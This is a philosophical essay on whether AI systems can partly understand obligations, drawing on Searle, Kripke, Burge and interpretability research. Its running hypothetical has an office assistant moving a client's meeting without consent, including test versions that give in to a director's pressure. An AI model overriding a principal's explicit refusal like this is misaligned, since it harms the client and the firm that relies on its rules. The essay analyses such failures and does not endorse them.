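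Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program never produces original intentionality by itself. A computer's symbols are about something only for the people who program and use it. If he is right, the assistant understands "must not" no better than the rule sheet does. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. But he wrote that the computer's understanding is "zero", like his car's, rather than partial.

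### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English, which tells him what symbols to hand back in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another the questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument is short:

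1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs it and understands no Chinese.
3. So running the right program isn't enough.

Searle later gave a more general version of the argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". Its premises are that programs deal only with the form of symbols, that minds have contents, and that form alone isn't enough for content. Searle concludes that a program alone isn't enough for a mind. The room is meant to make the third premise plausible.

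Searle thought that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He also thought that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, possibly even if its chemistry was different. But he didn't say what in the brain produces intentionality, so he couldn't show that a computer's hardware lacks it. He could only say that if the hardware had intentionality, the program wouldn't be the reason, since the same program could run on an arrangement of water pipes.

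The people outside could also ask about the office, still in Chinese, such as whether the assistant may recolour an entry, or what it owes Halden if it has moved the meeting by mistake. The man would hand back the right answer every time, even for cases that nobody had raised before, but he would have no idea that the questions were about permission rather than some other subject.

This man has the concept of obligation, since he does what the rulebook says because he thinks he is supposed to. He follows its rules in the full sense, but this doesn't help him understand the Chinese word for "must". A computer seems worse off, since it has nobody inside to accept the instructions and so only conforms to its program.

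### The system and the robot

A functionalist can answer with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To the suggestion that one subsystem of the man understands English and another understands Chinese, Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand too.

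John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that the process the man carries out in his head does understand Chinese, provided that it meets certain other conditions for understanding. Everyone agrees that the man himself doesn't.

This exposes a weakness in Searle's answer. If we ask the man in English whether the assistant may move Halden's meeting, he will say that he has never heard of Halden. If we ask in Chinese, he will hand us a correct answer with reasons. The English question tests only Hyde, and something can be true of a process inside a man without being true of the man. But McCarthy's point doesn't show that Jekyll understands anything. Searle complained that the systems reply simply insists that the system understands, and the proviso about other conditions leaves most of the argument still to be made.

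According to the robot reply, if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would connect with things in the world. The assistant already has a modest version of this connection, since some of the text it writes moves meetings. Searle answered by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Searle also pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. That is fair, but it doesn't do much to show that the assistant lacks understanding, since the assistant does have causal connections with the calendar and the clients. And Searle's answer about the man in the robot again relies on what the man knows, so it won't persuade anyone who sides with McCarthy.

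Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would stop doing so once we learned that a program explained its behaviour. So for Searle, no amount of good behaviour in the office could be evidence that the assistant has intentionality, because everyone already knows that it runs on a program.

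### Obligations that exist because people accept them

Understanding norms may require more of a mind than understanding hamburgers, because the firm's rule about client meetings depends on what people think and a hamburger doesn't. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that institutional facts in general, such as the fact that a piece of paper is money or that Halden is a client, exist because people accept them collectively, as "we" and not just as separate individuals. This acceptance is a form of collective intentionality. Once people accept that the firm can make rules for its office, its rules give them obligations and permissions that they wouldn't otherwise have. If the assistant has no original intentionality, it can't accept anything, alone or with others.

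The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares young children with great apes, argues that this capacity arose as humans evolved first to share goals with a partner and later to identify with a whole group and its ways of doing things. On his view, a norm is what "we" expect of any one of us. When Mira tells Jonas that he can't just ignore Halden's refusal, she speaks for the office and would expect him to say the same to her.

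Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, relied on both theories to argue that no evidence in sight justifies treating robots as social agents in a strong sense that requires understanding social norms. They began with animals. Some people think that a basic sensitivity to norms takes no mindreading, which is the ability to attribute mental states to others, so that animals might have it too. Brandl and Esken rejected this and then extended their case to robots, whose social behaviour, they argued, doesn't reach the level at which an understanding of norms becomes crucial. One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

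1. Social norms exist only because people collectively accept them.
2. An agent understands a social norm only if it has the capacity for such acceptance, which includes grasping what others think and expect.
3. Nothing that robots do is evidence that they have this capacity.
4. So there is no evidence that robots understand social norms.

The second premise is the weakest, because it doesn't follow from the first. Something that depends on people's attitudes can still be intelligible to those who can't share them. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids, predict whom its members will blame, and explain the rule better than they can, without ever accepting it. A defender will say that she accepts other norms at home and draws on that experience. That may well be how people come to understand norms, but it is a claim about human psychology that needs its own evidence, and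 it leaves open whether a machine could come to understand them in another way.

The third premise was easier to defend in 2017, when the robots researchers had in mind could hardly hold a conversation. Language models now write fluently about what people think and expect of one another, which may not show understanding but is relevant evidence. The conclusion is also modest, since a lack of evidence that robots understand norms is not evidence that they don't.

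### Plus and quus

One might expect people, at least, to have no trouble meaning one rule rather than another. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about this. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus:

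- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus.

The assistant's record raises the same problem. If every client meeting it has dealt with lasted less than three hours, and it never moved one without consent, it may be following the firm's rule or a bent rule that requires consent only for client meetings under three hours. How it handles a four-hour client workshop next week will distinguish these two, but it won't rule out a rule that bends at five hours. Any finite record leaves some bent rule like this open.

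Kripke had several objections to the obvious reply that she meant plus because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so her dispositions don't cover every case that addition covers. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and we don't conclude from them that she means some other function. More fundamentally, what she means is supposed to determine what she should answer, but her dispositions determine only what she will answer. In this respect, meaning is normative even when obligations aren't the subject.

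Kripke argued that the puzzle applies to machines too. Printing out a machine's program doesn't solve it, because the printout is more symbols, which people could also interpret in a nonstandard way. Real machines also break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine was built to do. If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, we call it faulty because its makers built it to add, but if they had wanted a quus calculator, it would be working perfectly. So what counts as correct for the machine seems to depend on its makers' intentions, as Searle would expect. But the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the makers meant addition, and pointing to a mechanism in their brains only gives him another machine to ask about. The puzzle therefore counts against machines in particular only if people have something that settles what they mean, and nobody has given a generally accepted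 account of what that is.

Machines may even have a small advantage over people, because researchers can look inside them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network at first memorised its examples, but later in training it used a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. The researchers discovered this method by looking inside the network. They couldn't have learned it from the network's correct answers to familiar sums, because a memorised table would have given the same answers. Looking inside didn't show them what the network ought to answer, but a brain scan wouldn't show what a person ought to answer either.

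The solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein is that we say someone means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough and we can correct her when they don't. Brandom also explains content in terms of the community, though his account differs in many ways. Neither account gives an obvious reason to exclude an assistant whose answers agree with the staff's and whom the staff can correct, unless belonging to the community requires something the assistant lacks.

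### The intentional stance

Searle assumed that there is a fact about whether a thermostat has beliefs, and that it obviously has none. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having beliefs is largely a matter of behaving in ways people can predict by attributing beliefs. *What does it take to be a social agent?* (Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic, 2020) illustrates the three stances Dennett distinguished. From the physical stance, we predict that a dry branch will burn because of what it is made of. From the design stance, we predict that a lift will take us to another floor because that is what lifts are for. From the intentional stance, we predict that a rabbit will run away because it thinks we are a threat and wants to avoid threats.

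Fernández Castro and colleagues add a social stance, which attributes norms and roles. Without this stance, it is hard to explain why a tired man hurrying to work stops at a red light. In their main example, a robot heading for the exit makes a detour around two people talking, though it has plenty of room to pass between them. We may call the robot a social agent if it consistently helps us predict its behavior to suppose that it is aware of a norm against walking between them. They mean this only as a useful way of talking and don't claim that robots are social in the way that people are. So they could accept most of what Brandl and Esken say, since those two were asking about a stronger kind of social agency.

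Semler thinks that a system has mental states if attributing them, which is to take the intentional stance, is useful for explaining what the system does. This is close to Dennett's own view. Semler doesn't think it's enough for the stance to be possible, because we could say that a volcano erupts because it wants to. But the stance doesn't have to be indispensable either, because neuroscience might in principle explain people without mentioning beliefs.

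Semler argues that language models fail even this moderate test. Trivial changes of wording could change their answers a great deal, and users could talk them out of their restrictions. A chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't settle on an object at the start, as a person would. Asked to generate its final answer again, it names a different object each time, and each one fits its earlier answers. Models were also better at decoding a simple cipher when the hidden message was a common phrase, and better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. We should expect these patterns from a system trained to predict text, but not from someone who understands ciphers or the alphabet, so the design stance predicts the models' behavior better here.

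These results also come from older models, and instability is a matter of degree that better training could reduce. The comparison also has a different result in the office example. If the assistant has read Halden's refusal and we suppose it believes that Halden has refused, we can predict that it will leave the meeting alone, tell Jonas not to book the large room, and say no when Mira asks whether Thursday is settled, none of which we could predict from the description "it predicts the next word".

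*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises this point. An explanation in terms of matrix multiplication or next-word prediction fits any output, so it is true but uninformative. It is also compatible with an explanation in terms of beliefs. Something in Jonas's brain explains why he cancelled the room, and so does his belief that the meeting is off. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) likewise criticises people who call models "just" next-word predictors without saying which capacity is missing. This criticism does not apply to Semler's examples of ciphers and sorting, because in them the design stance was used to make a definite prediction that proved correct.

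Grzankowski and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from isolated failures. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two", though Noah took them. Nobody concludes that these people can't reason. This comparison may excuse an occasional lapse, but if the assistant lost track of Halden's refusal whenever somebody rephrased a question, there would be little point in saying that it believed Halden had refused.

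### Representations inside language models

Other philosophers think that beliefs are internal states that represent how things are, regardless of what an observer finds useful. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that such theories place on representation, and argue that language models meet all of them. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

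Their main case study is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read off from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On its own, this accuracy might reflect only what the probes had learned to compute, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to change the colour of a square. The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so the model was evidently using this information itself.

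This makes it harder to say, as Searle did, that the information exists only in the eyes of programmers and users, because no programmer put a board into the model. Searle could still say that the model's states stand for squares only to the researchers. But he would then have to explain what more a brain state has, and citing "the right causal powers" does not yet explain it.

Othello also has legal and illegal moves, so it is a small test for deontic concepts. Goldstein and Levinstein note that its rules work rather like a grammar, so the result is weak evidence about whether models represent the physical world. The result is also limited as evidence about norms, because the model was trained on games made up of legal moves. Even if it represented the board perfectly, it had no need to distinguish a forbidden move from one that simply doesn't happen.

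Semler thinks there is insufficient evidence that language models have internal models of the world. In later tests on a wider range of tasks, these internal models were often incoherent. Language models that had learned "A is B" also failed to conclude "B is A". Semler places the burden of proof on whoever credits a model with a capacity, whereas Grzankowski and colleagues think that someone who seems to have a mind should get the benefit of the doubt.

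Semler also doubts that a model trained on text can represent anything except text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and impersonates one of the islanders. It does well until the other islander, who is in danger, asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which the octopus has never encountered. David Chalmers argues that a thinker without any senses could still refer to sticks through the people whose words it learned. Semler answers that Chalmers has shown this only for something that can already think.

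This worry seems less serious for the concepts of obligation and permission than for concepts of physical objects such as sticks, since nobody has seen or touched an obligation. People learn what they may do largely by being told, and in an office much of the demanding, consenting and apologising happens in writing, so a learner trained only on text misses less. It still misses the things that norms protect, such as an afternoon somebody has kept free.

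Even Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim that models have beliefs and desires. These require stable dispositions to act as well as representation, and they think that models' behaviour in games is suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions. Their disagreement with Semler is therefore mainly about representation. For norms, the open question of whether models have stable dispositions to act is more important, because a prohibition has nothing to restrain if the assistant represents Halden's refusal but has no steady aims.

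Grzankowski and colleagues propose a middle position, modest inflationism. They think we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models if we understand these in an undemanding way, as states with the right content and causal role. They urge more caution about consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency. Neither list includes understanding an obligation, which seems to belong partly on each. An agent seems to need only undemanding states to believe that the firm forbids the move, but it seems to need more before it could deserve blame for making the move.

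Durt, Fuchs and Froese, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, oppose attributing even modest mental capacities on the basis of fluent text. They argue that much of the meaning of language lies in common patterns of use, and that models capture the statistical outlines of those patterns, including clichés and biases. The assistant can write a decent apology to Halden because apologies follow patterns, and it needn't be sorry or grasp that it owes one. This plausibly explains the apology, but it doesn't fit well with Searle's verdict of zero understanding. If the patterns carry part of the meaning of "must not", a model that captures them has something the man in the room lacks, and the dispute is about what else there is to understand. Durt and colleagues point to conscious experience and to the parts of language use that never get written down.

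### If the sceptic is right

If Searle was right and the assistant understands nothing, it would still behave in the same way. Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives us no reason to expect any mistakes. The assistant could have full normative competence in the practical sense. It could recognise which rules apply, extend them to the job candidate whom no rule mentions, ask Halden before moving anything, and send a notice if something went wrong. Whether any actual system is that good is an empirical question, and the Chinese room has no bearing on it. Semler's doubts are relevant to that question because they rest partly on failures that a firm would notice.

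If the assistant moved Halden's meeting without asking, it would not have wronged anyone on Semler's account of wrongdoing, though the firm might have. Any apology the assistant sent would count as one only if the firm were apologizing. A firm that already takes responsibility for its software could accept this.

Semler also argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to such systems, even reliable ones, because what ought to be a moral action becomes mere behaviour. This is convincing for the email in which honesty to Halden conflicts with loyalty to the director, since nobody would have decided between honesty and loyalty. It is less convincing for moving an internal meeting, because the firm made that decision when it wrote the rule. If Mira reads the difficult email and sends it because she thinks it is right, she has made the decision, whether or not the system understood the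 draft.

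## What it would mean to understand obligation partly

Whether the system understood the draft may not have a yes-or-no answer. On her first morning, the employee knew that the rule about client meetings bound her but not that the client could lift it, so she seemed to understand the rule to some extent. Chen, Grimm and colleagues similarly write in *Machine understanding* that image recognition systems appear to have "some understanding" of objects, and language models some understanding of language. Some understanding could mean understanding a few things completely or many things badly.

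### Strict rules, good records and understanding

How strongly a norm binds also comes in degrees, and is easy to confuse with how well someone understands the norm. The scale from prohibited to prescribed measures this strength. Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to order phrases such as "it is suggested" and "it is required" by how much they demand. But an employee can fully understand a weak norm, such as the firm's suggestion to answer emails within a day, and badly misunderstand a strict one, such as its rule about client meetings.

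The other is how far behaviour complies. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, assign each norm a number φ, which is zero or more if the agent satisfies the norm and negative if it violates it. The worse the violation, the lower the number. They give each norm a weight α for its importance and combine the numbers in two ways:

- conscience score: Γ = Σ αᵢφᵢ
- normative deviation: Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

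Suppose the assistant logs a change in more detail than the firm requires, for which φ is 3, and moves Halden's meeting without consent, for which φ is −1. If both rules have a weight of 1, the conscience score is 3 − 1 = 2, which seems acceptable. The deviation is 0 + 1 = 1, because the extra detail doesn't offset the missing consent. The deviation is therefore the better measure of compliance, but neither number measures understanding. Batzorig and colleagues propose a filter that sits between an agent and its actions and corrects them as little as possible. The filter needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so an assistant with a good filter could have an excellent record regardless of what it understood.

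### Having a concept and mastering it

The best-known argument that people can have a concept they partly misunderstand is in Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979). Burge imagines a man who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists for years, but who also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, and odd to say that he had a true belief about some other ailment.

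Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use the word "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There he makes no mistake, but he isn't thinking about arthritis, because the word he learned means something else. What he thinks therefore depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

In another of Burge's examples, which involves obligation more directly, someone falsely believes that a contract must be written and signed. Suppose that Jonas believes this, though he knows a good deal else about contracts, for example that they bind both parties. He tells Mira that the firm has no contract with Halden because the two sides agreed everything by phone, and she tells him that he is wrong about contracts. If he had a private concept that covered only signed agreements, each of them would be right about their own concept,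 and they wouldn't disagree.

The same could be true of an assistant that treats a week's silence from a client as consent. This is a mistake about consent in Mira's office, but an identical copy would make no mistake in an office where staff and clients all treat silence as consent. So if Burge is right, nobody could tell how well the assistant understands consent just by examining its program.

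Someone can fully grasp a concept and still have false beliefs about what it applies to. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, contrasts a person who calls overstuffed armchairs sofas with one who can tell sofas from other things but believes that they are works of art. Sawyer thinks that the first only partially grasps the concept, while the second grasps it fully but has a false theory about sofas. By this standard, the employee who took "must not" to mean "will get punished for" had a partial grasp, because she would misclassify a breach that nobody could discover. A legal theorist who classifies every breach correctly but believes that obligations are just threats would have a full grasp. An assistant could likewise write a muddled essay on the nature of obligation and still have the concept. Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line. Greenberg (2007),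 in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, suggests that the person with the odd theory about sofas has arguably lost mastery of the concept.

Åsa Maria Wikforss objected to Burge that the experts' definition could be false, in which case the man with the sore thigh might have made no conceptual error. Sawyer answers that Burge stipulated that the doctors are right, and that such cases surely occur. The objection is even weaker when applied to the firm's rules. Doctors can be wrong about arthritis, but if the firm decides that silence doesn't count as consent, it can hardly be wrong about what counts under its own rule. With moral obligation, a whole community might be wrong, so it is harder to say who has misunderstood.

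Many philosophers explain Burge's cases by deference. The man can think about arthritis because he relies on doctors who fully understand it. Greenberg argues that people can have thoughts involving a concept they haven't mastered without deferring to anyone. For example, a student puzzling over conflicting duties may be working towards the thought that a promise creates only a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can override. She may never have heard the term, in which case she isn't relying on experts in its use. Newton reasoned about mathematical limits when arguably nobody fully grasped the concept.

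Greenberg applies this to moral concepts. Someone can think that an act is cruel without taking that as any reason against it, though on a plausible view she has then not mastered the concept of cruelty. This would reconcile the two sides of the dispute about the amoralist. The amoralist can have thoughts about obligation, as Brink held, without having mastered the concept, since mastery requires the link to motivation that Smith described.

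A critic can reply that these are only convenient ways of talking, and that the student has some simpler concept she fully grasps. Greenberg thinks critics say this mainly for theoretical reasons. Leading theories of what thoughts are about apply only to concepts a thinker fully grasps, and their defenders hope to explain the exceptions by deference to others. Greenberg argues that deference doesn't explain them, even where people do defer.

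I find the case for partial understanding in people convincing, but it doesn't show that any machine has it. Burge's patient, who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, clearly has thoughts, and the only question is whether his mistake stops them from being about arthritis. A medical database that listed arthritis of the thigh would contain the same mistake without understanding anything.

### Seeing more of the connections

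Philosophers who study knowledge often treat understanding as a matter of degree. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), Catherine Elgin argued that a child who has learned that people descended from apes, which isn't strictly true, has some understanding of evolution, though far less than a biologist. The abilities Hills lists also vary in degree, since an agent can draw the right conclusion in more or fewer similar cases.

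Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models:

- Conceptual understanding: the model has a single internal representation, or feature, that links many different descriptions of the same thing.
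- State-of-the-world understanding: the model links features into particular facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: the model has a rule that unifies many facts, and doesn't need to memorise them one by one.

An assistant with conceptual understanding of consent would recognise that saying "fine by me" and accepting an invitation can both express it. With state-of-the-world understanding, it would know that Halden consented on Monday but refused this morning. With principled understanding, it would see the connection between Halden's situation that afternoon and the job candidate's.

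Researchers can test for the conceptual tier by looking inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When the researchers raised its activity to ten times the normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for prohibition would have to pass similar tests. It should respond to "must not", to the German "verboten" and to a no-entry sign, but less to "impossible" or "dangerous". Strengthening it should make the assistant treat a harmless change as forbidden. Even then, the assistant might not understand that a client can lift the prohibition.

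A model can be on different tiers for different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that the more sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorised text and crude shortcuts, so one has to ask which mechanism handles a particular task. The assistant might apply a principle to client meetings but fall back on a stock phrase when someone asks about interviews, in which case its understanding would be patchy rather than weak throughout.

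Understanding also does not have to grow smoothly. Networks like the one that learned clock arithmetic can switch rather abruptly from memorising to a general method. Beckmann and Queloz note that such networks usually become simpler inside when this happens, so more understanding need not mean more stored information.

### Levels of machine morality

Computer ethicists have ranked machines in a different way. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, describes the four levels that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006:

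- An ethical impact agent affects people for good or ill, like a digital watch that makes its owner more punctual.
- An implicit ethical agent has safeguards that its designers built in, like a cash machine that won't pay out more than the account holds.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify conflicts between values and use ethical norms to resolve them.
- A full ethical agent has the self-awareness, intentionality and free will of a normal adult.

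Moor's four levels are not degrees of understanding. The watch and the cash machine understand nothing, and the assistant without access rights to client meetings is an implicit agent like the cash machine. Understanding might begin with explicit agents, but the levels don't distinguish an explicit agent that understands norms well from one that understands them badly. Full agency adds free will, which an agent may not need in order to understand a rule.

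In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classify machines by how autonomously they act and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts. As both increase, machines progress from operational morality, where designers have made all the moral decisions in advance, through functional morality, where the machine can assess some moral questions itself, to full moral agency. Sensitivity is fairly close to what the reasons view calls understanding, but autonomy is not, since a program can run unsupervised for months without registering that it has obligations to anyone.

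Czyszczoń criticises existing classifications as essentially one-dimensional and proposes grading systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability. Such grades might help regulators decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, but a complex, autonomous and unpredictable system could still understand nothing about obligation.

### How much a commitment can withstand

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes to measure how strongly an agent is committed to a norm by finding out what makes it fail. An agent has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, changing its approach if necessary. The change in limits has to make the task harder or easier. A student who does as well on a test in 45 minutes as she normally does in an hour has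 adapted, but doing as well on paper of a different colour wouldn't show that she had.

One of Fleig-Goldstein's examples compares three vegans. The first eats meat to be polite, or when she is very hungry and has nothing else to eat. The second eats it only when starving on a desert island, and the third would rather die. All three have some commitment, and the third has the strongest. Let B(x) be the set of constraints under which agent x fails. Then x is more strongly committed than y if B(x) is a proper subset of B(y), meaning that y fails under every constraint that x does, and under at least one more.

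Suppose that testers try three versions of the assistant and find that they move client meetings without consent under these conditions:

- Version 1: the director insists.
- Version 2: the director insists, or the conversation gets very long.
- Version 3: the conversation gets very long.

Versions 1 and 3 are each more strongly committed than version 2, but neither ranks above the other. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this because there is no general way to compare different kinds of constraint. Further tests could overturn the rankings over version 2, for instance if version 1 also gave in to flattery and version 2 didn't. But no further test could rank versions 1 and 3 against each other, since each already fails where the other doesn't.

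The proposal can also distinguish weakness from an exception. Two vegans might both eat meat on the island, one believing it is wrong and the other believing the norm doesn't apply to starving people. If a drug gave both of them more grit, the first might refuse the meat, while the second would still eat it. A firm could apply the same test to an assistant that moves a meeting when the client is in hospital. If the assistant does so only because the situation has overloaded it, giving it more time or memory should change its behaviour.

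Being strongly committed to a norm is not the same as understanding it. The experienced employee who moved a meeting to suit her lunch understood the rule thoroughly but was weakly committed to it. Fleig-Goldstein also allows that a system with this capacity for winning at chess is normatively committed to winning, but such a system might not understand what an obligation is. So the proposal is best suited to measuring how reliably a norm guides action, which is at most one part of understanding it.

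### An invented comparison of three programs

The scores in this example are invented and aren't evidence about any real system. Suppose the firm tries out a large language model, a small language model and a hand-written rule checker. Testers score each from 0 to 1 on five abilities:

- Inference: working out what the rules require, allow and forbid, including after a breach.
- New cases: extending the rules sensibly, as with the job candidate.
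- Justification: giving the right reason and sticking to it when Jonas offers a bad argument.
- Self-application: recognising that a rule binds the program itself, and that it owes something after breaking one.
- Guidance of action: leaving the meeting alone in actual work.

| Ability | Large model | Small model | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| New cases | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
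| Justification | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Self-application | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Guidance of action | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The large model beats the small one on every ability, so it understands the rules better however much each ability matters. This comparison only requires the testers to rank the two models correctly on each ability, so a score of 0.8 for inference doesn't have to be worth the same as 0.8 for justification.

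The large model and the rule checker are harder to compare. The large model is better at new cases and justification, and the checker is better at the other three. The large model has the higher average, but only because an average gives all five abilities the same weight. Let w be the weight of guidance of action, and let the other four abilities share the rest equally. The overall scores are then:

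- Large model: 0.725(1 − w) + 0.4w
- Rule checker: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

With equal weights, w is 0.2 and the large model leads the checker by 0.66 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the checker leads by 0.70 to 0.56, though neither program has changed. Their scores are equal when w is about 0.31.

Part of the dispute between the accounts of understanding is about these weights. Someone who thinks that the employee with the lunch appointment understands the rule perfectly may give guidance of action no weight at all, which puts the large model ahead by 0.725 to 0.5. A philosopher who thinks that "I ought to" has to move whoever sincerely judges it will give guidance more weight. More testing can't settle this, though it can show which programs differ and where. It is therefore usually more informative to report the five scores than a single total. (Researchers who study norms in animals have proposed a framework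 with several dimensions for similar reasons.)

A real version of this test would need evidence that its scores track understanding. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala did something similar for algorithms. They proposed a hierarchy of levels of understanding and validated it in a study with students before applying it to language models. For the calendar rules, testers could first check that experienced staff score higher than new employees.

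### Whether understanding obligation is all or nothing

Some philosophers would object that nobody can understand obligation partly, because deontic concepts depend on one another. Sellars held that having one concept requires having many others, and this seems especially clear for obligation and permission. An agent that couldn't see that forbidding a move rules out permitting it would understand neither "forbidden" nor "permitted".

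But an agent may need only part of the network. It could reason well with "must", "must not" and the mere absence of a prohibition without seeing what the director adds by expressly permitting something. It would still have enough of the connections to think about most of the calendar rules.

A more radical holist says that a concept consists of all its connections, so an agent with fewer of them has a different concept and may grasp that one fully. On this view, Mira acquired a new concept of permission when she learned that a team leader can't ban what the director has allowed, and she and Jonas don't really disagree about contracts. That is hard to believe, but even if it were true, an agent's concept could overlap more or less with the standard one, and "partly understands obligation" could describe the overlap.

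The network argument does show that an average can mislead. The assistant without access rights to client meetings might score 1 for guidance of action and 0 for everything else, an average of 0.2, even though it doesn't understand the rule at all. An agent needs some minimum score for inference before its other scores count towards understanding.

Another objection is that being bound is a yes-or-no matter. The assistant either may move Halden's meeting or may not, although some rules are stricter than others. But understanding this needn't be yes or no, since pupils understand prime numbers more or less well even though every whole number is either prime or not.

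The objection is more serious if it concerns the agent's own standing. If understanding the rules makes an agent answerable for breaking them, and an agent is either answerable or not, understanding might seem to be all or nothing too. The legal age of majority shows why this doesn't follow. People mature gradually and at different speeds, but in many countries they gain full legal capacity on their eighteenth birthday. The law can also set different age limits for different purposes. In England, a child can be prosecuted from the age of ten but can't buy alcohol until eighteen.

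Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, recommend a similar approach to machines. They think the debate about the conditions for moral agency has become confused and offers little practical guidance. They would rather ask how, and to what extent, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. The answer could differ between practices. For example, a firm might let the assistant explain a change to a client long before letting it choose between honesty and discretion.

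The comparison with legal majority has a limit. Age is a workable substitute for maturity because most people's abilities develop roughly together. A machine's abilities may not, so the firm would be unwise to base its threshold on the average score. If it required at least 0.5 on every ability, none of the three programs would qualify. Even the large model, which has the best average, would fail because it scores 0.4 for guidance of action.

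The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different difficulty in *The Emergence of Thought*. He thought we can describe nature as mindless, and we can describe beliefs and intentions, but we lack a way to describe what comes in between. If a dog stays off the sofa, saying that it thinks it must not climb up may credit it with too much, while saying that it has a habit may credit it with too little.

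There may be something to describe even when we lack the words for it, and for the new employee we have enough words. We can say that she believes she must not move the meeting and then list what she doesn't know, just as Burge described a man with many beliefs about arthritis and one that is false. The five scores do this more systematically. But using "must" to report her belief is fair only if she has enough of the network for the word to fit. With a neural network halfway through training, we can list what it does and still not know whether any of that amounts to thinking about an obligation. This difficulty remains for agents near the bottom of the scale, but it gives no reason to deny degrees further up.

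### Where the four accounts allow degrees

Functionalists can accept partial understanding most easily. A norm's role in reasoning and planning has many parts, and a state can play some but not others, or play them only in familiar situations. Functionalists still need to explain how much of that role a state must play to represent an obligation and not just a preference or a penalty.

Brandom's account allows degrees in how well someone keeps score. It implies that partial understanding is normal, since speakers commit themselves to consequences they haven't noticed. A participant's standing can also vary by topic. Mira and Jonas might accept the assistant's word about room bookings but not about consent. Whether they hold the assistant to a particular claim, however, doesn't come in degrees.

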